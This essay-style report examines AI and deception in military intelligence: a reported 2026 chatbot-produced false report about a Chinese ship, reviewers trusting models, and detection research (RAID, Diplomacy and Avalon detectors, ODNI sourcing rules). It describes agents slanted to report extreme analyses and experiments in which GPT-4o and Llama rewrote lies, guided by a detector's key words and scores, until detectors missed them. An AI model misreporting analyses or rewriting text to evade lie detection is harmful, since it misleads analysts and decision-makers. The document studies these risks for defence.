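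Repeated runs can expose that choice. Miao and colleagues have agents try many reasonable analyses, then measure how extreme the reported one is among them. When they applied this to the human teams' immigration study, 13.5 percent of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5 percent. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a related check that replays the same agent on resampled data, which nobody can do with a human analyst. Each of Miao and colleagues' analyses cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes, so an agency could run dozens for an important question.

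Repeating a question helps reveal the effect of framing only if the wording varies. A hundred runs of "find signs of an exercise" would all lean the same way and make the answer look reliable. Allen and Peterson recommend running neutral, confirming and disconfirming versions of a question and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning, but they did not test whether this leads analysts to better conclusions. In the tank example, the analyst would see from the gap between 11 and 60 percent that the answer depended heavily on his wording. He still would not learn that the agent who reported the blood was working for the other side, because every version of the question would draw on the same three reports.

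## The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot. None of the published accounts describes deception by an opponent. The episode is still relevant to deception because it shows what can happen after a model gives a wrong answer, whereas laboratory experiments usually stop at the answer. Aircraft took off because of the false report, and a falsehood planted by an opponent might have had the same effect.

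### What CNN's sources said

Lillis and Cohen first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts and misidentified what the ship was carrying. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Officials did not examine the report closely until shortly before the planned boarding, when they found the mistake.

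The whole account depends on anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passages of CNN's text that say who vouched for what:

| Claim | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
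| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The four people may each have seen part of the episode, or they may all have heard the same account from a colleague. Later news stories don't settle this because they retell CNN's, and counting them as separate confirmations would be circular reporting. At least one also added an error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the problem, while CNN's text credits officials.

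The government has neither confirmed nor denied the story in its published replies. A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not replied when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

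CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may matter little. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The cause of the mistake is also unclear. The chatbot may have invented a detail, misread an intercept or repeated an error from a web page.

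It may also have drawn too much from a true detail. Suppose, as an illustration, that the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and food factories use. Suppose also that one ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme, that every such ship lists pumps, and that one in 200 of the other ships does too. Even with a likelihood ratio of 200, the pumps would raise the chance that this ship is carrying nuclear parts to only about 2 percent. The cargo could fairly be described as "consistent with a nuclear programme", but it would almost certainly not be "components of a nuclear weapons programme".

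### From the manifest to the aircraft

The analyst began with intelligence about a manifest, which only records what somebody declared. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the information came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. An obvious check would have been to look for separate evidence of the cargo, such as the shipper's usual trade or an inspection at an earlier port. To deceive the analyst at this stage, an opponent would have needed to put a false manifest, or a false report about a genuine one, into a channel that American collectors were already watching.

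When the chatbot merged the manifest with web pages and intercepts, somebody needed to trace its conclusion to particular passages. An analyst who asked which page or message mentioned nuclear parts, and checked the answer, might have found that none did. A rule that every judgement must cite its source would help, provided that someone opens the source. A deceiver would have wanted false material in both the open sources and the intercepts, so that each seemed to confirm the other, as the radio traffic and the agents' reports did in Operation Fortitude. That takes much more work than forging one document. But the chatbot reached its false conclusion without any such help, so a deceiver might have needed only to slightly reinforce an error it was already making.

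The analyst then accepted the answer. Someone who knew nuclear equipment could have said whether the items made sense, but none of the accounts mentions such a person. Because of the war, American officials were already looking for suspicious cargo in the Middle East, so a deceiver following Magruder's principle would have had a ready audience without supplying anything at this stage.

Turning the chatbot's answer into a standard report did damage by making it look more trustworthy. Ynet says military decision-makers are used to treating the format as reliable, and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, says it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such a report normally assume that a trained person read the underlying material and chose the wording with care. That assumption was reasonable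 when a trained person had to spend time producing the report. Software can now produce the same headings and phrases from any text in seconds, so the format is almost no evidence of how much work went into the judgement. The report lacked a plain statement that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and without one, readers could not have told the chatbot's guess from an expert's finding.

The report then went out across the military. It is unclear from the accounts whether a supervisor approved it or what a supervisor would have checked. Each new reader was further removed from the manifest and had less reason to ask about it. Wide circulation could also put such a report into an archive that other analysts' models search, where a model could retrieve it as an official document when someone later asks about the ship. The models in the experiments of Schuster and colleagues generally preferred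 claims from government agencies, so a model could present the first chatbot's mistake as confirmed by the government. Nobody has reported this happening in this case.

Officials looked into the report only when the military was about to use force. Their reason for doing so is not public. This last check arguably worked, and a military that always examined its intelligence this closely before boarding a ship would be fairly safe from this particular disaster. But most intelligence reports lead to less dramatic results, such as a name on a watch list or a line in a briefing, and these decisions presumably get less scrutiny. A false report that never led the military to launch an aircraft would also be much less likely to reach CNN.

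The check that caught this error might well have missed a planted story. The officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, evidently by finding that its report did not match the underlying facts. If an opponent had supplied a false manifest and a matching intercept, the chatbot would have summarised the evidence correctly and the officials would have found no mismatch. They would have had to doubt the evidence itself while armed personnel waited to board.

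A third country or group that wanted the United States and China to fight would have a motive to try this. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that a special operations leader warned in August, a month before CNN's story, that AI-enabled deception made a large conflict more likely. The ship episode suggests that a deception need not be very elaborate to be dangerous, but also that an attempt could fail late, for reasons the deceiver can't control or even see.

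### Whether reviewers catch a model's errors

Research on chatbot users gives some reason to doubt how well people check the work of military AI, which is the usual defence of using it. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes a Wharton business school study which found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. They relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study described in the same article found that a popular chatbot's normal behaviour made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Defense One (2026), which also ran the article, quotes a concern that experienced analysts may stop using the "gut feeling" that helps them spot rare exceptions.

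These findings are about chatbot users in general. Intelligence analysts are trained to doubt their sources but also work under more time pressure, and it is hard to say which matters more.

Two experiments come closer to reviewing an analyst's work. Human experts accepted most of the reports they reviewed from Miao and colleagues' politically slanted agents, though those reports contained defensible analyses rather than plain mistakes like a wrongly identified cargo. The security professionals tested by Ranade and colleagues accepted most of the forged threat reports, but they could not look anything up. The officials who examined the ship report were able to look things up, and they found the error. Together the results suggest that reading a polished report is a poor way to check it, and that going back to the underlying material works much better.

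Adding reviewers helps only if each of them goes back to the sources. Suppose a reviewer who does so catches half of all serious errors. Three such reviewers working independently would miss 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the second and third assume the first has already checked, 50 percent get through, even though three people have approved the report.

A proper test of the ship problem would give trained analysts finished reports, some containing a model's wrong judgement, and vary whether the reports identify the source of the judgement. It would measure how many errors each group of analysts caught, how many sound reports they rejected, and how long they took. A second version would test for deception by putting the error in the source documents instead of in the model's reading of them.

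### The case for speed

The Pentagon was pressing for faster adoption of AI before the episode. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy intended to make the military an "AI-first" force. According to Schuler, it covers battle management and decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", and includes a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities more quickly. The Jerusalem Post quotes a memo that proposes giving leading AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff, at all levels of classification. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System during the war. None of the accounts connects Claude or Maven with the report on the ship.

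Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind, because in a possible war with China the side that decides faster could stay a step ahead. Opponents are using the technology too. Schuler notes that Anthropic had recently disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to track American warships from public information. Speed can also protect against deception, because an analyst who gets through the routine reports in an hour has the rest of the day to examine an unusual one. A true warning is also useful only if it arrives before the attack.

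Some evidence suggests that the tools save time. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of material in Breaking Defense, cites independent tests in which military planning teams using AI agents completed their analysis of a mission 36 percent faster than control groups, with equal or better quality. The figure deserves some caution because the summary leaves out the number of teams and promotes an eBook from Scale AI, a company that sells such systems. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some early results have not lived up to the hype.

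Even if the figure is right, average quality is a poor guide to the risk of rare, grave errors. If a system makes such an error in one product out of 100, a test of 20 products has an 82 percent chance of containing none. But the time saved leaves room for checks. If 36 percent faster means 36 percent less time, a ten-hour task takes 6.4 hours, and a team could spend another hour reading the sources behind its main conclusions and still finish more than two hours sooner.

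How long an army can spend checking a report depends on how soon the chance to act will pass. A warning of incoming missiles may leave only minutes. A cargo ship moving at 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in two hours, which aircraft can easily make up. Taking two hours to review the manifest and the intercepts with somebody who knew nuclear equipment would probably have done the operation very little harm.

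### Rules for checking, and who would apply them

On paper, the Pentagon already requires some of this. Its principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement in using them, as Schuler notes. Yet officials learned that a chatbot had been involved only when they looked into the report. CNN's sources also said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", a remark Ornedo quotes. Hegseth's strategy promises to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and someone in a hurry would probably see a rule that a second person must read the sources as one of those barriers.

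Within days of CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter refers to "potential AI-hallucination" in intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed. The letter relies on "a public report" for this, so it doesn't confirm CNN's account. An investigation with access to the chatbot's records could confirm it and establish whether the chatbot had read any false material.

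The senators also cited the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Who or what was at fault is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people, not AI. Both explanations could be true if people were supposed to catch an error in the data and didn't.

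Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Pentagon can give three million people a chatbot much faster than it can train specialists to check the chatbots' output.

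## Detecting deception from wording and from the opponent's interests

Officials apparently checked the report about the Chinese ship against the underlying evidence, but such a check does not help if an opponent has forged the evidence. A machine might give analysts another reason for doubt by searching a document's wording for signs that the author is lying, or by working out what the opponent would gain if the analyst believed it. An opponent can now easily remove the signs in the wording with a language model. It is harder to hide who gains, but a machine can work that out only if it has information about the opponent's goals, and researchers have tested this method mainly in games.

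### Lies rewritten to pass as true

People who invent an event tend to describe it a little differently from people who remember one, for example with less detail about what they saw and heard. People who rely on intuition to spot lies do barely better than chance, but programs can learn these differences from labelled examples. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 3,653 such programs, whose average accuracy was 74 percent.

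Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested whether a language model could disguise the differences between true and false stories. They used 243 true stories by people describing a recent event in their own lives, and 262 false ones by people who had seen only a short summary of such an event and invented the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, and in a second experiment GPT-4o, rewrote only the false stories, to make them seem true.

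Volunteers then rated ten stories each. When they judged truthfulness directly, they could not tell true stories from false ones even before the rewriting. They did slightly better when they rated only how detailed a story was. The researchers also tested a simple program that counts words and short phrases.

In the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o whom to fool. When the target was human readers, they told GPT-4o that people would take detail as a sign of truth. When the target was the program, they gave GPT-4o the ten words and phrases the program relied on most, such as "ago" and "recent", and the program's current estimate of how likely the story was to be true. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen true story scored higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

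| False stories | People rating detail | Word-counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 67% |
| Rewritten to fool people | 50% | 65% |
| Rewritten to fool the program | 61% | 48% |

Each rewriting worked only on its intended target. The program caught 80 percent of the original lies but only 55 percent of those rewritten to fool it. Keeping its detector secret could therefore give an agency some protection, but not full protection. In the first experiment, GPT-4-turbo had no information about the detectors and rewrote the lies to seem truthful to people. This still reduced the share of lies caught by a more accurate program, a small language model, from 80 to 65 percent.

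The follow-up by Pfründer and colleagues, from October 2026, compared how well people and a language model could rewrite stories to reverse a detection program's verdict. Each had up to ten attempts per story and saw the new verdict after every attempt. The researchers used only stories that the program had classified correctly and with confidence, so before any rewriting it detected every lie. It still detected 47 percent of the lies after people had rewritten them, but only 9 percent after Meta's Llama 3.3 had.

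Some of that fall would have happened without any attempt to deceive. When Llama paraphrased the lies once, with no mention of deception in its instructions, 35 percent passed as true, compared with 54 percent on its first deliberate attempt to deceive.

The result for plain paraphrasing matters to an intelligence agency because its own software rewrites documents. Pfründer and colleagues tested only paraphrases in English, but they raise the possibility that a foreign report may lose the signs of lying when a model translates or summarises it. An agency that uses such a detector should at least run it on the original text.

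People succeeded in making 52 percent of true stories look false, while Llama succeeded with only 4 percent. An opponent could use that skill to discredit a genuine leak by circulating a version that sounds made up.

All these stories were about personal experiences, such as a trip to Italy or a friend who needed somewhere to stay. A forged military order is not supposed to read like a memory, so it may not contain the same signs. Wording also cannot expose a source who believes what he says. General Cramer, whom the British drove past the troops preparing for D-Day, honestly described what he had seen.

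### RAID and the value of a feint

Between 2004 and 2008, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to detect deception from the opponent's interests. Its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making program (RAID) built software to estimate where an enemy was in a city battle, what he would do next and how he might be deceiving. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, write that the software was meant to identify which explanations of the evidence would benefit the enemy most if the friendly side accepted them. It was also meant to look for things an enemy plan depended on, since the enemy would have reason to hide those, and for events that its earlier expectations could not explain.

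*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports that RAID also compared what the enemy would lose by attempting a deception with what he would gain if it worked. In a simplified example with invented figures, four enemy teams move towards the east side of a building. If this is a feint, the enemy loses the use of those teams for a while, which counts as a loss of 2 points. If the defenders believe it and shift a platoon to the east, he gains 10 points. With a 40 percent chance of success, the feint is worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 points, so the software should flag a possible feint. If twelve teams had moved, the loss might be 8 points and the feint would be worth −4, so the software could treat the move as genuine.

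By this reasoning, the Mincemeat letters should have looked suspicious, because they required very little of the British and would weaken the defence of Sicily if the Germans believed them. The test is also more specific than the intent warnings in the MisBelief experiment, because not every document meant to persuade benefits the enemy.

In 2005, DARPA tested RAID in simulated battles of about two hours each. A Blue commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 Red teams, which five experienced wargamers controlled as they liked. Four experts in operations and intelligence advised the Blue commander in half the games, and RAID did so in the other half.

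Each pair of games had the same commander, mission and starting positions. The two games took place several days apart, and their order varied so that RAID would not always benefit from what the commander had learned. Nobody told the Red players which kind of opponent they faced, and they could not identify it in interviews afterwards. The organisers discarded a few pairs in which something had compromised the comparison.

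Blue's score depended on mission progress, enemy losses, and its own and civilian casualties. RAID did better than the staff in 11 of 18 pairs. If the two were equally good, RAID would still win at least 11 pairs about 24 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. RAID's advantage may also have had little to do with deception, since its predictions of where enemy teams would go were, on average, about twice as accurate as the staff's.

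The Red players attempted nine feints, of which RAID identified four and the staff three. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. With so few feints, RAID's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 14 to 79 percent. Because RAID and the staff advised in separate games, they may not have faced the same feints. The account also doesn't report the number of false alarms, which matters because a system that called every movement a feint would have caught all nine.

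The result is even less relevant to intelligence work because both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit, as in chess. Red could not hide a team, send a false report or make an empty building look occupied. It could deceive only by making real moves meant to mislead. RAID therefore had to guess only why Red made a move, while an analyst usually has to determine first whether the move happened.

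Later games were more realistic, with Blue initially knowing of only 20 to 25 percent of the Red force. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, measured how large the circles around the estimated positions had to be to contain half of the enemy's actual positions. A radius of 76 metres or less was enough for 60 percent of RAID's estimates, compared with 115 metres for the staff's. This is good evidence that RAID could locate hidden fighters in a simulation, but Kott and Milks do not report how many deceptions it caught.

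They make a useful argument for comparing such a system with people. The system's error against the truth depends partly on the deceiver's skill, so a poor system can look good against a clumsy deceiver. If human experts receive the same misleading information, the difference between their errors and the system's is a better measure of the system. This is close to the analyst comparison, except that RAID replaced the staff instead of assisting them.

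### Bait, switch and edge

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, so a player can promise one move and make another. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for false promises in the game. It uses part of CICERO, a Meta program that plays Diplomacy at a human level and can estimate how good a position is for each player.

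The detector first turns a message into the moves it proposes. For an offer from Italy to France, it then calculates three differences in the players' prospects:

- *Bait* is how much France would gain by accepting the offer instead of following its own plan, if Italy kept its promise.
- *Switch* is how much worse off France would be, having accepted, if Italy broke its promise instead of keeping it.
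- *Edge* is how much Italy, when breaking its promise, would gain from France's acceptance.

In an invented example, France's position is worth 10 points if it follows its own plan and Italy keeps its promise. If France accepts Italy's offer, its position is worth 12 points if Italy is honest and 7 if it is not. The bait is 12 minus 10, or 2, and the switch is 12 minus 7, or 5. Betraying France is worth 14 points to Italy if France cooperates and 11 if it does not, so the edge is 3. All three values are positive, so the offer is attractive to France, dangerous for it and profitable for a dishonest Italy.

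A trained program uses these three numbers and the wording of the message to decide whether to raise an alarm, so the opponent's interests may not fully explain the results. The test used 1,000 messages, including 80 lies, from games in which the players had marked their own lies. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of lies caught.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
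|---|---|---|
| Detector using CICERO's estimates | 95% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 9.5% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised and predicted moves | 15% | 6.5% |
| Earlier program using text and the players' relative strength | 26% | 17% |

*Results from Wongkamjan and colleagues.*

The detector flagged 20 messages and was wrong about one. Llama, when asked directly, flagged nearly half of all messages, including 412 honest ones. Only 8 percent of the messages were lies, so flagging messages at random would have given a precision of 8 percent, and Llama's flags were almost worthless. Llama had CICERO's prediction of the sender's moves but tended to treat any difference between the prediction and the message as a lie. It was a small model from 2024, and a current one might do much better.

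The detector's one false alarm was a promise from Germany to Russia, which Germany kept even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it. The calculation can identify a temptation to lie, but people do not always act on it.

The detector missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate. It cannot assess a lie that merely feigns loyalty or leaves something out. Many lies in intelligence are of this kind, because a planted report usually describes a situation rather than offering a deal.

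On a second, much larger collection of games, the detector's precision was 73 percent. Human reviewers checked its alarms by comparing what players had promised with what they did. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the alarms could make people stop and question an offer, but have not yet tested whether players who receive the alarms make better decisions.

### Why most alarms would be false

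A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how common deception is. Suppose 1 report in 100 is deceptive, and a detector catches 80 percent of deceptive reports but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 reports, it flags 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged reports, or about 7 percent, are deceptive.

In the terms of the earlier calculations, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. That is fairly strong evidence, but the odds of deception started at only 1 to 99. The same calculation for the published detectors gives these results:

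| Detector | Lies caught | Honest texts wrongly flagged | Alarms that would be right if 1 report in 100 were deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Small language model on original stories (Kleinberg and colleagues) | 80% | 24% | 3% |
| Llama on Diplomacy messages, asked directly | 55% | 45% | 1% |
| Diplomacy detector using CICERO | 24% | 0.1% | 69% |

The Diplomacy detector looks far better here because it rarely flags honest messages, but its 0.1 percent false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm among 920 honest messages. If the true rate were five times as high, which is quite possible, only about 31 percent of its alarms would be correct. It would also miss three-quarters of the deceptive reports, so the absence of an alarm would be very weak evidence that a report is honest.

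An alarm that is right 7 percent of the time can be useful if analysts respond to it only by checking the report further. The agency in the example would check about 13 reports for each deception it found. If analysts instead discarded every flagged report, they would lose 990 honest reports along with 80 deceptive ones.

The detector would be more useful on reports that already deserved suspicion, such as papers from a briefcase that washed up on a beach. If a quarter of such finds were deceptive, about 73 percent of the detector's alarms would be right.

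Combining the two approaches might also help, because rewording a lie does not change who benefits from it. Suppose one detector uses wording and another uses the opponent's interests, each with the rates in the example and with independent errors. About 39 percent of the reports that both flagged would then be deceptive, but they would both flag only 64 percent of all deceptive reports.

### What the games supplied

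In both games, the rules limited what a player could do and the scoring defined his goal. Intelligence analysts have to infer an opponent's aims, partly from evidence that he may be falsifying. The Allied planners who tried to make the Germans fear for Norway misjudged what Norway meant to Hitler, even though they were reading German messages. Kott and Ownby warn that habits, culture and emotion can lead an enemy to choose very differently from what is theoretically best.

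The number of players was also fixed. In the case of the Chinese ship, anyone who wanted the United States and China to fight would have benefited from the false report, so asking who gained would have produced many suspects and no proof against any of them. A true report can benefit an opponent too. If his army is strong, he gains when the other side believes it and stays away.

Researchers can also learn the truth after a game. The RAID simulation recorded every position, and the Diplomacy players marked their own lies. Kott and Milks looked for real battles to use instead but found very few with good enough records of where the enemy had been. An intelligence service may discover a deception years later or never, which leaves few reliable examples for training a detector or estimating how common deception is. That is why the 1 in 100 in the example is a guess.

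An opponent who knows how a detector works can also plan around it. He might choose an expensive deception because the software rules it out as too expensive for him. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), which proposes a framework for human and AI analysis of adversaries, describes opponents who imitate someone else's behaviour, create evidence that fits no explanation well, or strengthen a wrong explanation that the defender is already likely to accept. It also says that no method of inference can fully protect against an adversary who understands how the method works.

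### Language models that reason about motives

RAID needed machine-readable information and could not use spoken or written reports. Language models can read such reports, so they could in principle extract from an archive the information needed to calculate the opponent's interests.

The closest attempt in 2026 again used a game. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on a simplified version of Avalon. Two of the five players secretly belong to the Evil side and try to sabotage the group's missions, while an honest investigator tries to identify them from the results and the discussion. For each of the other players, the model writes one explanation of the evidence that assumes the player is Good and another that assumes he is Evil. This format builds in Heuer's advice to compare several explanations. The model then rates how suspicious the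 player is and describes what he believes. If the rating is high, it also describes what he wants the investigator to believe.

The best version correctly named both Evil players in 18 of 25 games not seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18 without this training, while three other leading models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, solved between 12 and 16. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 12 with the same kind of prompt. Guessing would succeed about one time in six, because the investigator has four suspects and knows that two are guilty.

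Language models had written nearly all the dialogue in those games, and the results for 20 games between people were less clear. The best version from the first test fully solved 35 percent of them. The untrained model solved 20 percent with the same kind of prompt but 40 percent with another. Training did improve the model's running list of suspects from round to round. Saad and colleagues have not tested it outside Avalon, and an analyst, unlike an Avalon player, rarely knows how many of his sources are lying.

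Zhang and colleagues used their two observers to test whether models use a source's record of accuracy. Reasoning about the source's motives would complement this. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for people's ability to monitor both the reliability and the motives of those who try to influence them. The double agent Garbo had an excellent record, so only his motives could have revealed his deception.

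Language models may judge an opponent's motives too charitably. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how people and models explained a whistleblower's actions. The models gave more weight to duty and concern for others, and less to self-interest and the wish to do harm. The researchers also measured the models' internal activity and found that the signal for the latter two motives was already weak there, so the bias did not arise only in the final answers. An enemy general is very different from a whistleblower, and a prompt that identifies someone as an enemy might well change the result. But if the same tendency affects military questions, a model asked about an opponent's motives will underestimate how much he stands to gain by lying.

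## Source-checking rules and the BENGAL research programme

No detector can yet reliably identify which reports are lies, so analysts depend heavily on procedure. American intelligence analysts have to describe their sources and state their uncertainty in prescribed ways, and they can use a checklist when they suspect deception. Most of these rules are older than chatbots, and language models can follow some of them much better than others.

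### What a report must contain

Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) apply to finished reports, whether or not a model helped to write them. *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203) dates from 2015 and sets nine standards, all of which ODNI kept when it revised the directive in 2023. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, taking into account "possible denial and deception". They must separate the evidence from their assumptions and conclusions. They must also assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have grave results, and should name signs that would change their judgement.

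The directive also defines the words analysts use to express uncertainty. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" 80 to 95 percent. Confidence refers separately to how good the basis for the judgement is. An analyst might write that an attack in the north is likely, then add that he has low confidence because all the evidence comes from one radio link. He must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. Strictly speaking, doubt about the link should also lower the likelihood, but the second sentence at least shows the reader where the weakness is.

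Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires an endnote for any judgement that depends on a source, so that a reader can find the document. The endnote should cite the most original source in usable form, which directly counters circular reporting. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of which sources are most important and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

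The description of a secret source must come from the original document, and an analyst who changes it substantially has to explain why. This rule should stop a model from making a weak source sound better as it rewrites, provided someone compares the two descriptions.

In a crisis or an urgent military operation, an agency may send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources up to 30 days later. This exception would suit a deceiver, because an operation like the planned boarding of the Chinese ship would be over long before the 30 days were up.

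An ODNI standard from December 2024 covers how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, according to Federal News Network. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) recommends amending the analytic standards as well.

### Whether models comply

The U.S. Air Force has asked how to test a model against Directive 203 but has not published a test. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* sets out the question, which comes from the intelligence staff of the 55th Wing. The staff point out that a model can invent sources and give different answers to the same input, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did this.

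John Borek and Seth Marcotte scored the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's rating scale and compared the results with human analysts' work. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. They scored highest on analysing alternatives, explaining implications and arguing clearly. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time*, which assessed 13 models on data that change over time, also found that models struggle to express uncertainty and to document how they reached their conclusions.

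The models were weak on the standards that would expose a doubtful source and strong on the ones that make a report persuasive, which is a bad combination for detecting deception. Newer models may do better, but an agency should look at the scores for each standard, because a good average could hide the weakness.

A good forgery could still deceive an analyst who fully complied with the directives. Von Roenne could have cited the Mincemeat letters correctly, discussed Sicily as an alternative and chosen the right word for his degree of certainty. The directives require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, but analysts need other methods to assess it.

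### The deception checklist

*Deception Detection*, a guide by practitioners on the IrregularChat Wiki, recommends a four-part checklist for information from anyone who may have a reason to deceive, such as a foreign government or a secret source.

- **Motive, opportunity and means.** Would the opponent gain by deceiving us, can he get a false story to us, and does he have the resources to do it?
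- **Past practice.** Has this opponent deceived people in this way before?
- **Manipulability of sources.** Could the opponent control the source or feed it false information?
- **Evaluation of evidence.** Does the report hold up at every step, including translation, and does it agree with other kinds of evidence?

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives more detailed questions for each type of source. For an intercepted conversation, the analyst should ask who translated it, whether the translator knew the slang, and whether the text is a full transcript, a summary or an excerpt. The primer also recommends judging the information separately from its source, because an excellent source can pass on third-hand gossip.

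Suppose a listening post records this invented order: "4th Brigade will reach the northern crossing by Thursday night. The bridging company will meet you there." A model given only those two sentences can answer very few of the questions on the checklist.

| Part of the checklist | What the text shows | What other records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Defenders who believed the order might move north | Whether that would expose something the enemy wants to attack |
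| Opportunity and means | Nothing | Which radio link carried the order, whether the enemy knows others are listening, and whether he has units that send false messages |
| Past practice | Nothing | Whether brigades moved as ordered after earlier messages on this link |
| Manipulability of sources | Nothing | Who can transmit on the link |
| Evaluation of evidence | The order makes sense, since a brigade may need a bridge to cross a river | Whether the message is complete, who translated it, and whether photographs show the brigade moving |

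A model can help with the right-hand column if the archive holds those records and the search finds them. If not, the correct answer is "unknown", and an agency should test whether its model gives that answer or makes a plausible guess.

The missing records, such as which link carried an order, can matter more than the order's words. This example uses the same invented figures as the earlier calculation for a source that the enemy may control. If the order came over an encrypted link that the enemy thinks is safe, and the chance that he is using it to deceive is only 2 percent, the order should raise the estimated probability of a northern attack from 20 percent to about 40 percent. If it came over an open channel and the chance of deception is 40 percent, the same order should lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 15 percent. Without a record of the link, a model can't determine whether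 the order should raise or lower the estimate.

### Competing hypotheses

Analysts also need a way to combine the answers. Heuer developed a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, which applies his advice about comparing several explanations. The analyst marks in a table how well each item of evidence fits each explanation, tries to rule explanations out, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.

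Bruce gives a successful example from March 1990. Libya had made it look as if a fire had put its chemical weapons plant at Rabta out of action, and American intelligence reports had accepted the fire as real. A recent graduate of the CIA's course on deception used competing hypotheses to show that it was staged. A simple table based on Bruce's account would look like this:

| Evidence | Real fire | Staged fire |
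|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Fits | Fits |
| Ambulances at the plant | Fits | Fits |
| Burned tyres that explain the smoke | Does not fit | Fits |
| Burn marks painted on the walls | Does not fit | Fits |
| An undamaged plant, still in production | Does not fit | Fits |

The smoke and ambulances were part of the deception, and they looked like strong evidence only to someone who had not considered that the fire might be staged. The technique therefore depends on including deception among the possible explanations.

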